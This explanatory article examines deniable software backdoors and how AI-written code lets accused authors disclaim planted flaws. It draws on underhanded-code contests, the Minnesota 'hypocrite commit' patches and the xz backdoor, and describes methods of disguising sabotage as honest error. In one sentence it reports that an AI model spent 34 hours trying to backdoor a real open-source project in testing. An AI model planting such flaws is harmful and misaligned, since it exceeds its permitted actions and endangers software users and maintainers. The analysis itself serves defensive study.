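# AI-written code as cover for deliberate sabotage in software supply chains

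## What makes a planted software flaw deniable

Sabotage of the software supply chain is the deliberate planting of harmful code in software that other people will install or build on. The supply chain consists of the people, code, packages (bundles of reusable code), build systems (which turn source code into working programs), and registries (which distribute packages) through which software reaches its users. A saboteur anywhere along it can insert an openly malicious program or, less conspicuously, a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone break the software's security. The saboteur can reasonably hope that whoever finds the vulnerability will take it for a mistake, because programmers make such mistakes constantly.

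AI tools now write much of the world's code, and they also introduce flaws by accident. A programmer accused of planting a dangerous flaw can therefore now say that an AI tool wrote it, and nobody can tell whether that is an excuse. The term "AI authorship" covers both code that a tool wrote and code that someone only claims a tool wrote.

Even the factual part can be hard to settle, as a dispute from the summer of 2026 showed, though it was about authorship, not sabotage. The security company Wiz found a vulnerability in a public code repository of the data company Snowflake. By opening an issue (a public bug report) with a specially crafted title, a stranger could run commands on a machine that does automated work for the project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw Advanced Security Missed*, the flaw went live on June 18, and Snowflake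 fixed it on June 23, the day Wiz reported it. In August, Wiz published an account that blamed a change by Copilot, the AI coding assistant of the hosting company GitHub.

Most coverage repeated this, as The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* recounts, until reporters at the security news site The Hacker News read the underlying changes. Copilot had changed a different file. GitHub attributes the unsafe change to a Snowflake engineer and says Copilot's repair feature neither reviewed nor contributed to it. When Snowflake accepted the changes, it combined them all into a single record, which included a line naming Copilot as co-author. Wiz (2026) revised its post to say it is unclear whether the change was AI-assisted, but still maintains that Copilot checked the code and passed it. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub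 Copilot flaw*, Wiz's technology chief said the distinction between human and AI contributions was "becoming a bit harder to establish".

All that effort went into identifying who wrote a few lines in a public project with a full history. Working out the writer's intent is harder, and was already hard before AI tools existed.

### How code reaches its users

An open-source project keeps its source code in a repository that anyone can read. A contributor records a change to the code as a commit, which has fields for an author and a date, and submits one or more commits to the project as a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes and publish releases, accepts or rejects the pull request. Accepted code goes into the next release, which a build system turns into a package. A registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) distributes the package, and other people's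 software fetches it automatically as a dependency. That software may itself be a dependency of something else.

These chains get long. According to GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), which drew on more than 45,000 active repositories, dependencies make up 80% or more of the code in most applications. The median JavaScript project had 10 direct dependencies, but the median rose to 683 when dependencies of dependencies were included. These figures are several years old, but *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by automated testing, still describes most modern software as relying on thousands of outside components. A flaw in one small package can end up in products whose makers have never heard of the person who wrote it.

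*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) sorts past attacks on open-source projects by where the harmful code entered. In 2021 an intruder breached the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites, and added malicious commits. Developers noticed before any release, so the flaw never received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For vsFTPd and ProFTPD, two file-transfer programs, attackers infected the official release packages instead. The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression library, reached its targets through other software that depended on the library.

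An attacker who hijacks an account to plant a flaw can hardly claim it was a mistake, and GitHub's analysts call gaining access this way the most blatant indicator of a backdoor. Deniability matters most when a named contributor, perhaps with a good record, submits a change through the normal process and a maintainer accepts it. That is also when the contributor benefits most from saying that an AI wrote the code.

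### Bugs, backdoors and bugdoors

A backdoor is a means of access or compromise that someone deliberately puts into software and hides from its users. A deniable backdoor, or bugdoor, takes the form of an ordinary programming error. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early study of the xz case, defines it as a backdoor that one can plausibly argue was a genuine bug. Underhanded code is the wider term for anything that looks innocent to a reader but does something harmful. A computer runs a bugdoor the same way it runs an accidental bug, so the difference between them lies in the author's intent.

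Researchers were once fairly unconcerned about telling planted flaws from accidental ones. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) documented 50 real flaws and sorted them by origin as malicious, intentional but non-malicious, or inadvertent. The middle category covered flaws such as a remote-debugging feature that also lets intruders in. They granted that "characterizing intention is tricky" and that a malicious flaw could pass for an inadvertent one. Still, they expected the distinction to work in practice because hardly anyone accidentally creates a Trojan horse, a program that poses as a useful service while abusing its user's rights.

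They wanted to distinguish accidental flaws from malicious ones because the difference affects how to spend money on security. If most flaws are accidents, code review and testing are a good use of money. If the serious ones are malicious, it may be better to hire more trustworthy programmers and pay for more penetration testing.

The argument is good for Trojan horses but not for bugdoors, and later writers were less confident. Wysopal and Eng, in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, wrote that it is impossible to determine the intent of all of an application's logic. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a three-part test: a backdoor subverts the purposes its maker disclosed, runs without the consent of the computer's owner, and can be controlled by an undisclosed party. Under this test, a vulnerability alone does not make a mechanism a backdoor. Zdziarski accepts that one could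 argue a manufacturer left something vulnerable on purpose, but adds that this is difficult to demonstrate in practice.

Statistics on malicious code can miss deniable flaws. GitHub's analysts found that 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behavior. These advisories accounted for only 0.2% of the alerts developers received, because the packages involved were mostly obscure. The analysts concluded that most vulnerabilities are mistakes, which is very likely right. But the 17% includes only explicit malice, so a bugdoor that passed for a mistake, as its author intended, would be counted in the other 83%.

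### The parts of a backdoor and the views of a system

Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, tried to say exactly where the line runs between a backdoor and an accident, and how much of it an analyst can see. They begin by taking a backdoor apart into four components, and argue that without any one of them it would not function:

- The *input source* is where the attacker's input comes from. It might be a network connection, or even the system clock.
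- The *trigger* is a condition on that input, which is either satisfied or not.
- The *payload* is whatever takes the program from a satisfied trigger to the privileged state.
- The *privileged state* is the condition in which the attacker has access or powers that the system should have refused.

Borland's database program Interbase, one of Wysopal and Eng's examples, contained a fixed username and password that worked on every copy. The input source is the login, and the trigger is a match with the built-in credentials. The payload is just the step from that match to an open session, and the privileged state is control of the database and, through it, of the system. The credentials went undetected for seven years and came to light in 2001, shortly after the source code became public.

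The second half of the framework is about who knows what. Thomas and Francillon model a system as a finite state machine, θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ), where S is the set of possible states, i is the starting state, F is the set of final states, and Σ is the set of conditions that can move the system from one state to another. The function δ: S × Σ → S gives the next state for each state and condition. For a login screen, the states might be "waiting", "logged in" and "refused", and the condition "password matches" moves the system from "waiting" to "logged in".

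They consider four versions of this machine for the same system. The *developer's* version is the system as the developer understands it. The *actual* version is the program as it is. The *expected* version is what the user believes the program does, and the *reverse-engineered* version is what an analyst arrives at by dissecting the program and watching it run. A backdoor is an intentional construct that is wholly or partly present in the developer's version and the actual one, but not in the version the user expects.

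An analyst can study the program and find out what its users were told. Deniability is difficult to assess because only the developer knows what the program was meant to do.

### Why a memory error is different from a hidden password

A hard-coded password like the one in Interbase has a route from trigger to payload that anyone can read in the code. If the input equals a certain value, the program lets the user in. Thomas and Francillon call such a transition explicit. They treat every backdoor of this kind as intentional, because somebody had to write the comparison and so it must have been part of the developer's version.

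Suppose a program copies a user's input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking that it fits. Input that is too long spills into the neighboring memory, and an attacker who composes the excess carefully may be able to make the program do things its code never provided for. No line of the program describes the route from the oversized input to the attacker's control, and that route exists only once somebody exploits the error. Thomas and Francillon say that an analyst *creates* a non-explicit transition like this one, rather than *discovering* it as they would an explicit transition.

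This gives three classes, distinguished by which versions of the machine contain the construct. The last row shows legitimate privileged access, such as an administrator's login, for comparison.

| | Developer's | Actual | User's expected | Reverse-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if found |
| Deniable backdoor | Cannot tell | Yes | No | Yes, if found |
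| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No | Yes, if found |
| Legitimate privileged access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A deniable backdoor differs from an accidental vulnerability only in the programmer's intent, which nobody can inspect, so the two are indistinguishable on technical grounds alone. If two programmers write the same unchecked copy, one out of carelessness and the other for a spy agency, their programs are identical, and even a better scanner could not tell them apart.

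Code that cannot prove a flaw was planted may still shift the odds somewhat. The likelihood ratio measures how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if someone planted the flaw than if someone made an honest error. If saboteurs copy common errors faithfully, the ratio for the code alone will be close to one. It may not be exactly one, because saboteurs, unlike careless programmers, need a flaw worth exploiting. GitHub's report describes bugdoors as "conveniently exploitable" bugs, and that convenience is weak evidence of sabotage.

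Stronger evidence has to come from elsewhere, and Thomas and Francillon list some possible sources. Version control logs can show when a flaw was introduced and under whose name, as they did after the failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. With closed-source software, an analyst can compare successive versions and ask whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. Code that does nothing but raise someone's privileges and never runs in normal operation suggests intent, as does an explicit check placed in front of a bug. But Thomas and Francillon concede that all of these rely on human intuition and fall short of concrete proof.

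Under these definitions, a flaw counts as a deniable backdoor only if someone can argue, on non-technical grounds, that it was intentional. If there is no evidence of intent of any kind, it counts as an accidental vulnerability, even if a saboteur planted it and left no trace outside the code. This is a reasonable rule for analysts, who should not accuse people without evidence, but it means that nobody can use the classes to estimate how much sabotage there is.

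In one survey of eleven real backdoors, nearly all of them in routers, cameras and video recorders, none was deniable. Each had an explicit path from trigger to payload, and the trigger was typically a fixed password or a secret command. The researchers concluded that the implementers should be held accountable. The only deniable example they analyzed came from the academic literature, where another group had modified the web server Nginx to demonstrate a technique that used a deliberate bug as the trigger. Even in that example, the payload would look intentional to anyone who found it.

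People had already recognized all eleven cases as backdoors, and a successful bugdoor would not have been included, so zero out of eleven doesn't mean that deniable backdoors are rare. The survey does show that many people who plant backdoors have not bothered with deniability, at least in the firmware of cheap devices.

### What a saboteur gives up for deniability

A saboteur might want more than deniability. In *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) rated weaknesses in encryption software from the saboteur's point of view, for secrecy, utility and scope. They call whoever introduced a weakness the saboteur, even if it was an honest mistake, which lets them compare known accidents with suspected plots on the same scale.

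"Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems" divides secrecy into three properties. Undetectability is how hard the weakness is to find. Lack of conspiracy reflects how few people had to know about it, and how little it took to install it and keep it hidden. Plausible deniability is how easily people could believe the weakness was benign or unintentional once it was found. A weakness can have one property without another, so a flaw that is very hard to find may still be impossible to pass off as benign or accidental after its discovery.

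Schneier and colleagues give a low rating for deniability to Dual EC, an algorithm in a US government standard for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. Whoever chose certain constants in the algorithm could have picked values that let them predict its output, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had chosen them. Schneier and colleagues see no benign explanation for knowing the secret that makes this prediction possible. They also mark Dual EC down for requiring a conspiracy, since someone had to get the algorithm into the standard and then get companies to use it.

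Heartbleed, a memory error in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, gets a high rating for deniability. It let attackers read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, including passwords and secret keys, and went unnoticed for about two years. Most people believe it was an accident. A 2006 flaw in Debian's version of OpenSSL and a duplicated line in Apple's certificate-checking code also appear to have been accidents and get the same rating.

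The ratings are reversed for *control*, the saboteur's ability to limit who else can exploit the weakness. Dual EC is high on control because only the holder of the secret can use it. Heartbleed, the Debian flaw and the Apple flaw are all low because anyone could use them once they were public. Schneier and colleagues infer that control and deniability are in tension, because a weakness that only its author can exploit takes careful design, which tends to require more people and to look less like an accident. A government that wants to read other countries' messages without exposing its own has a reason to give up some deniability for control, unlike a criminal who does not care who else gets in.

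The evidence for this tension is five historical cases and ratings that Schneier and colleagues call subjective. The argument is also a little circular, because the three cases with high deniability are the ones that look like real accidents, and a real accident would naturally seem deniable. The tension still makes sense without these cases, and AI authorship does not obviously remove it, because a backdoor that opens only to one secret key needs explaining whether a person or an AI wrote it.

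AI authorship may matter more to their reason for calling the Debian flaw deniable. They write that an honest engineer who lacked expertise in cryptography could have caused it. On this view, deniability depends on who wrote the code, because a novice can claim such a mistake more plausibly than a leading cryptographer can. With AI-written code, the cryptographer can claim that the tool made the mistake.

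### Three things an accused author can deny

A person accused of planting a flaw can deny writing the code, knowing about the flaw, or intending harm. Different evidence bears on each denial, and AI authorship affects each one differently.

The most direct way to use AI as an excuse is to deny having written the code. Before AI, people making this denial blamed a colleague or a stolen account. Records could in principle settle who wrote the code, but they can also mislead. In the Snowflake case, the co-author line showed that Copilot had taken part in the pull request, and people read it as showing that Copilot wrote the faulty lines. The denial also excuses less than it seems to, because someone still submitted the code under their own name and someone else accepted it. A blog post on software teams, *'AI Wrote It' Is Just the New 'Steve Wrote It'*, complains of hearing "AI wrote this function"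 in a tone that suggests no human had approved or deployed it.

AI authorship probably helps an accused person most in denying knowledge of the flaw. People could always deny knowing about an ordinary memory error, since even those who type every character themselves often overlook such errors. But it is now more believable that an author never read the code at all. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper proposing security checks for AI-generated code, describes developers who respond to a failure by handing the error message back to the AI instead of tracing through the code. It also cites the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his own contributions to it. If respected engineers work like this, it is no longer strange for an accused person to say they never looked at the flawed code.

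AI-written code makes it harder to infer intent even from the class of backdoor that Thomas and Francillon considered unambiguous. They could infer intent from a hard-coded password because whoever wrote the comparison had to know what it was for. When a tool generates the code, the submitter knows about the password only if they read the code or asked for the password. The inference was already fallible, since Thomas and Francillon mention device makers who unknowingly shipped third-party software containing a backdoor. AI tools put individual programmers in a similar position with code submitted under their own names. A programmer could plausibly overlook a password check in a change of ten thousand lines, but hardly in one of ten.

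Someone who successfully denies knowing about a flaw may still have been careless, especially if they submitted the code without reading it. Zdziarski deliberately excludes negligence from the test and leaves it to existing legal remedies.

The last denial, of having meant harm, can still hold after the other two points are proved. Thomas and Francillon note that many manufacturers describe the backdoors in their products as leftover debugging functions or as a way of updating settings. Such a manufacturer admits writing the code and knowing what it does, but claims it belongs in the category that Landwehr and colleagues called intentional but non-malicious. AI authorship has little bearing on this denial, because a person can ask a tool for a backdoor, and the malice is then in the request. The relevant evidence is what the person asked for, what they did with the access afterwards, and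 whether they had lied about who they were. However, the harmful aim need not be a human's. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model spent 34 hours on such an attempt.

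## Contests and experiments in planting flaws that look innocent

Thomas and Francillon's argument that a well-made bugdoor looks just like an accidental bug is theoretical. Since 2004, several programming contests have tested how well people can write harmful code that looks innocent. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested real reviewers by sending flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them the flaws were deliberate.

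### Programs that miscount votes

In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, Wheeler (2020) describes the earliest contest in writing innocent-looking flawed code that he could find, held around the 2004 US presidential election. Horn (2004), in *The Obfuscated V contest*, asked for a program that appears to count votes for Kerry, Bush and Nader correctly but favors one of them. The program could count correctly until election day, so that a test the day before would find nothing wrong. Judges read the code by eye and picked the entry that looked most correct, which won if it miscounted the votes.

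Wheeler, at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, examined 40 of the published entries, including two of his own, to see whether simple checks would catch them. Even readers who knew the code was malicious had trouble finding the flaw. Horn's published descriptions of four entries were wrong or misleading, or described an attack missing from the code. In one, Horn attributed a miscount to a pair of easily confused characters, which were in the program, but faulty arithmetic elsewhere caused the error.

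Many entries also contained a very common mistake in how they printed numbers, which was unrelated to the planted flaw and apparently accidental. Someone who finds a flaw in a saboteur's program therefore can't assume it is the planted one.

Five familiar kinds of problem accounted for 25 of the 40 entries, and many entries relied on mistakes that programmers make in ordinary work. Wheeler chose five simple checks, such as compiler warnings and a ban on confusable characters, and found that together they would catch 30 entries. Of the other ten, one got through only because of a bug in the compiler's warnings, and Wheeler judged that six would look suspicious to a human reader, which left three. Wheeler picked the checks after studying the entries and did not run every check on every program, so the 75% catch rate is probably too optimistic for new code.

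### Points for plausible deniability

Horn's contest inspired Scott Craver, now a professor at Binghamton University, to start the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. In different years, entrants had to write C code that miscounted votes, shaved money off financial transactions or leaked information to an eavesdropper, but that would look innocent to a fellow programmer reading it.

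The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gave a flaw more points if, after its discovery, it was "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error". It also rewarded short, readable code and flaws that rarely showed themselves by accident. Entrants explained their programs in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing how it worked. Humor, spite and irony earned extra points, so the scores do not measure deniability alone.

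The last round dealt with nuclear disarmament. Inspectors want to confirm that a warhead contains fissile material before its owner destroys it, but a full scan would reveal design secrets. One solution is a program that compares the scan with a reference and outputs only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that the owner could get a "yes" for a fake.

Linus Åkesson won the contest from a field of more than 40. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) explains that his program checked that the scan contained enough energy, then compared it with the reference by a standard method. But two parts of the program used different formats for the numbers passing between them. As a result, the comparison ignored half of the scan and flattened the differences in the rest, so a country could remove most of the fissile material and still pass.

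The judges liked how ordinary the rest of the program was. It had 60-odd lines, and a reader who missed the mismatch would find nothing else suspicious. A programmer could also plausibly have overlooked a clash between two definitions in different files. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the round, lists plausible deniability among the judging criteria in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

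One runner-up's flaw was a single missing letter, which would be very easy to pass off as a mistake, but Craver doubted that anyone could trigger it with a realistic scan. Another losing entry copied the data into an elaborate structure for a job that needed only a simple loop, which Craver called "somewhat suspicious". Craver seems to have treated unnecessary code as a sign of intent, much as Thomas and Francillon do.

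Even Åkesson's flaw would have been hard to use deniably. To exploit it, the host country would have had to build a decoy containing a little fissile material and another source of the right kind of energy. An inspector who opened the decoy would have had evidence of intent that did not depend on the code.

### Borrowed mistakes and ignored warnings

The Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, invited entrants to plant innocent-looking flaws in encryption and login software. The security company Paragon Initiative Enterprises won a 2015 track that asked for a backdoor in password checking. Attackers can sometimes work out which usernames exist from how long a website takes to reject a login, and the company's entry claimed to fix this weakness. The new code did address it, but also allowed anyone who could predict a supposedly random value to log in, typically as the administrator.

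The company said that a developer in a hurry could plausibly have made every one of its choices, because a well-known cryptographer had just written about the problem. It had taken one of the weak parts almost word for word from a real product, so an accused author could say the mistake came from that product. Someone who blames an AI tool makes much the same defense.

Paragon adds that its own auditors would have spotted the flaw immediately, so this excuse, like the one for the Debian flaw, would work only for a non-expert. Wheeler notes that many winners of this contest exploited highly technical weaknesses in cryptography, and concludes that specialists must review such code in depth.

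Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In 2017, its developers used the first Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest to find out where the language misleads readers. According to Wheeler, many entrants reused the name of a built-in feature for something else. The developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest and kept extending them afterwards. Another common theme was harder to address by changing the language.

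Warnings affect deniability as well as detection. Some tools flag a dangerous construct unless the programmer marks it in the code as deliberate. An author who has added such a mark can hardly claim to have missed the construct, but can still claim to have thought it was safe. Ignoring a warning is weaker evidence, because honest programmers do that too.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Developers propose changes to the Linux kernel by emailing patches to its maintainers. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could introduce a vulnerability through a patch that looks like a minor repair. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

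Wu and Lu (2020) say in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* that they first studied 138 older patches by other people that had introduced bugs, to learn why reviewers find such bugs hard to catch. They then looked in the kernel for "immature vulnerabilities", weaknesses that do no harm because one necessary condition is missing. They chose three and wrote three patches, each under five lines. Each patch addressed a real minor bug but also supplied the missing condition.

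The researchers sent the patches from an anonymous email account. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they planned to point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct version. They say that the maintainers agreed in all three cases and that no flawed patch entered any version of Linux. They concluded from the experiment that planting bugs this way is practical.

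The maintainers give a different account. In *Trust and the Linux kernel*, Kroah-Hartman (2025) counts four patches, sent under false names between August 9 and August 21, 2020. Maintainers rejected one immediately, recognized two more as incorrect, and suggested fixes for those two. The researchers had intended the fourth to be vulnerable too, but they misunderstood the code and the patch was valid. A maintainer accepted it, and the kernel developers later removed it because of the false name. The University of Minnesota also reports four patches, one of them valid, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), but says that none of the four got past review.

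The two sides disagree about whether maintainers caught the flawed patches, which is what the experiment was meant to measure. Wu and Lu's description implies that maintainers approved flawed patches until the researchers stopped them. Kroah-Hartman says that maintainers caught every flawed patch and that the paper ignored this, though he adds, "We got lucky." *Not In My Git Yard* similarly credits luck and manual review with stopping the known attempts to backdoor widely used open-source projects. Even if everyone agreed on what happened to the three flawed patches, they would be too few to show how reliably maintainers catch such flaws.

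The valid patch was meant to contain a flaw but did not. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the flaw existed in the developer's version of the system but not in the actual one. Anyone who inferred the authors' intent from that patch would have wrongly concluded that they meant well.

### Consent, the ban and the withdrawal

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had already accepted the paper when critics noticed its abstract in November 2020. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories sent the conference's chairs a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They objected that the researchers had apparently experimented on people without an ethics board's approval, and warned that open-source developers might stop trusting academics. They also feared that flawed code had reached the kernel and could spread to other releases without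 the fix.

Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals, and had collected no personal data. They admitted they had not consulted the university's ethics board beforehand, though the board later decided the study was not human research. They apologized for wasting maintainers' time. They also said they had told the kernel community about the general risk and reported their findings before submitting the paper. According to Linderud and Torres-Arias, members of the kernel's core team said they had never known about the work.

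The argument continued in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). René Mayrhofer, one of the signatories, argued that wasting people's time in an experiment without their consent is itself a harm, and that this experiment had also deceived them. Another reader pointed out that companies test their staff with fake phishing emails without asking each employee. The reply was that someone senior authorizes those exercises, and employees have probably accepted them as a condition of work. This seems right, and it also suggests the researchers could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission without warning every reviewer.

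In April 2021, researchers at the university submitted new, poor-quality patches to the kernel. Kroah-Hartman suspected another round of the experiment, said that developers should reject all submissions from the university, and began a review of everything it had contributed. On April 24, Lu, Wu and Pakki apologized for the extra work in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). The researchers withdrew the paper two days later, which Kroah-Hartman said was hours before the IEEE planned to revoke it. The IEEE then stated that the paper had violated its ethical guidelines.

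### Honest errors in the same set of patches

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results of the review on May 5. Kroah-Hartman reports that 95 developers re-examined 435 commits and found 349 correct. Of the other 86, 25 were faulty but had already been fixed by later commits, and 39 still needed fixing, for a total of 64 faulty commits, or 15% of those reviewed. Kroah-Hartman gives the error rate as about 20%, which fits only if all 86 are counted as errors.

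The university says everything it submitted before August 2020 was in good faith. If so, the group's 64 honest errors outnumbered its three planted flaws by about twenty to one. Maintainers accepted all 64 errors but, according to Kroah-Hartman, rejected the three planted flaws. Nobody counted the other honest errors that maintainers rejected, so these figures don't show whether they were better at spotting sabotage than honest mistakes.

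Everyone relied largely on the researchers' own admissions to learn which mistakes were deliberate. Kernel developers even had trouble wording their own notices. One notice described commits from the university's addresses as sent in "bad faith". In a post to the kernel mailing list, Machek (2021) quotes an exchange in which a developer agreed that the wording should distinguish malicious changes more clearly from valid fixes.

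The April patches came closest to a test of telling planted flaws from honest ones, because Kroah-Hartman had to guess before anyone had confessed. The university maintains that the patches were unnecessary and poor but sincere. If so, an experienced maintainer guessed wrong, though understandably, given what the same university had done the summer before. One commenter at LWN called the patches "indistinguishable from bad faith acting". The senders' record raised at least as much suspicion as the code did.

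### How to measure whether readers can tell

The likelihood ratio for a verdict of "planted" is the share of planted flaws that readers call planted, divided by the share of accidental flaws that they call planted. Suppose those shares are 60% and 20%. The ratio is then three. A reader who calls every flaw planted has a ratio of one, so their verdict provides no evidence.

Every entry in the underhanded-code contests is malicious, so the contests cannot provide the rate for honest flaws. They do not really provide the rate for planted flaws either, because the judges know before they start reading that every entry contains one. In Bannet, Price and colleagues' *Hack-a-Vote* (2004), student teams planted malicious code in a voting program and then searched for the code their classmates had planted, but they also knew there was something to find.

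The contests show that skilled people can write flaws that look like accidents, but they are a poor guide to how often a saboteur would succeed. A maintainer who expects honest work would probably be easier to fool than a contest judge. However, a real saboteur has to fit the flaw into someone else's project and give a reason for the change, while a contest entrant writes a short program from scratch.

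In *Bugdoor vs Backdoor*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2024) considers it very easy to join a big project and add exploitable code. Aitel knows of no serious hacking group that hasn't played with the idea, and thinks the Minnesota paper deserved more appreciation. Aitel gives no examples, so these claims rest on one practitioner's word. Aitel also notes that using a bugdoor can expose it, because attacks on memory errors sometimes fail and a failed attack can draw attention to the flaw.

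A better experiment would mix planted flaws with accidental ones from similar projects, keep the proportions secret, and ask readers to judge whether each flaw was deliberate. Researchers could give the same set to AI reviewers. They could not run the experiment on unsuspecting Linux kernel maintainers, because the kernel's guidelines now allow active research on developers' behavior only if the developers opt in. People who have opted in are likely to read more suspiciously than usual.

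## The xz backdoor: what looked innocent and what proved intent

Whoever put a backdoor into xz in 2024 has never explained their actions, unlike the Minnesota researchers, who eventually said which of their patches they had meant to be flawed. Investigators therefore had to infer intent from the records, which are unusually rich because the culprit spent more than two years doing mostly useful work on the project in public. Some of the culprit's acts could not have been accidents, but others could have been, and people judged those very differently once they knew about the backdoor.

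### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

xz Utils, to give the project its full name, is a compression tool and code library found on nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin maintained it for years in his spare time. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, traces the attack back to October 29, 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a trivial patch, a settings file for text editors. More patches followed, which Cox considers fine even in retrospect, and Collin began accepting them in early 2022.

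That spring, two other names appeared on the mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" complained that patches were stalled and that the project needed a new maintainer. "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens offered sympathy, then asked why Collin didn't pass the project on. By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

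Kumar and Ens were probably fake. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in stolen data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that the encryption keys for such accounts on Proton Mail dated from the day of their first post or a few days before. Users can replace their keys, however, so the accounts may have been older. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, from the security company Kaspersky, finds similar misspellings and grammatical mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. None of this was obvious in 2022, when Collin was behind on his patches and real users could have been annoyed about it.

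Jia Tan had permission to change the code directly by the end of 2022. Collin published his last release before the attack in January 2023, and Jia Tan published the next one in March. By then Jia Tan was also answering users and announcing releases. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, labeled every line the account had changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. They suspect Jia Tan used automatic translation, given the number of languages. They also warn that large language models could make this kind of credibility much easier to build.

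### Two releases and a slow login

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added files to the project's test data. Compression projects keep many such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that the software handles them. Two of the new files concealed program code. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Its release archive contained a script, missing from the public repository, that activated the hidden code when someone built xz for certain Linux distributions.

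The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but several distributions modify it in a way that loads the xz library. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the input source was an incoming connection, the trigger was a message signed with the attacker's private key, the payload was the hidden code, and the privileged state was the power to run any command on the server without logging in. An ordinary login would have left a record, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) points out.

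Two problems soon threatened the attack. On February 29, a developer proposed a change to another Linux component that would have cut the connection between xz and OpenSSH. A few days later, a memory-checking tool began reporting errors in the new version. On March 8, Jia Tan published a fix that Cox calls a misdirection. Jia Tan made the real repair a day later by updating the two test files, saying the new versions would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed the same day, and Jia Tan and several little-known accounts pressed distributions to adopt it.

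Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time on a development version of Debian. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He first suspected Debian's own package, then found that the releases from the xz project were already compromised. He warned Debian privately on March 28 and published his findings the next day. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the constantly updated openSUSE Tumbleweed. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

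Copies of the backdoor were still circulating more than a year later. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the firmware security company Binarly, reported them in publicly available Docker images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* puts the count at 35 from a limited search, so there may well be more. At least 12 were Debian images, according to the security company Anvilogic, and people had built further images on top of them. Debian's maintainers knew about the findings and chose to leave the old images up.

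### Why nobody took it for an accident

Freund's report made an innocent explanation unlikely. A programmer can forget a check or mistype a condition, but cannot accidentally encode a working program inside two compression samples and write a script to extract it. The script's absence from the repository was weaker evidence, because release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks. Its content revealed the sabotage, because someone had altered a standard script to run the hidden code.

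The backdoor also worked only for the holder of one private key. Schneier and colleagues expected this kind of control to make a backdoor harder to deny, and here it did, because nobody adds a check for a secret key to a compression library by mistake.

That settles what the code was for, but someone could have stolen Jia Tan's account. Freund thought this unlikely because the account's owner had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes with other developers. In Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), a page on the project's website, Collin says that Jia Tan created and signed both compromised archives. A signature proves only that the signer had the key, but an intruder would have needed both the key and the account, and would have had to keep up the correspondence without the real owner noticing.

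One of Freund's smaller clues was less solid. He noted that no test in version 5.6.0 used the suspicious files. But Collin, in his later review of the commits on the Tukaani site, says that the test script automatically picks up any file in that directory, so adding the files was enough to have them tested. The case didn't depend on this detail, but a similar mistake could matter a great deal where there is less evidence.

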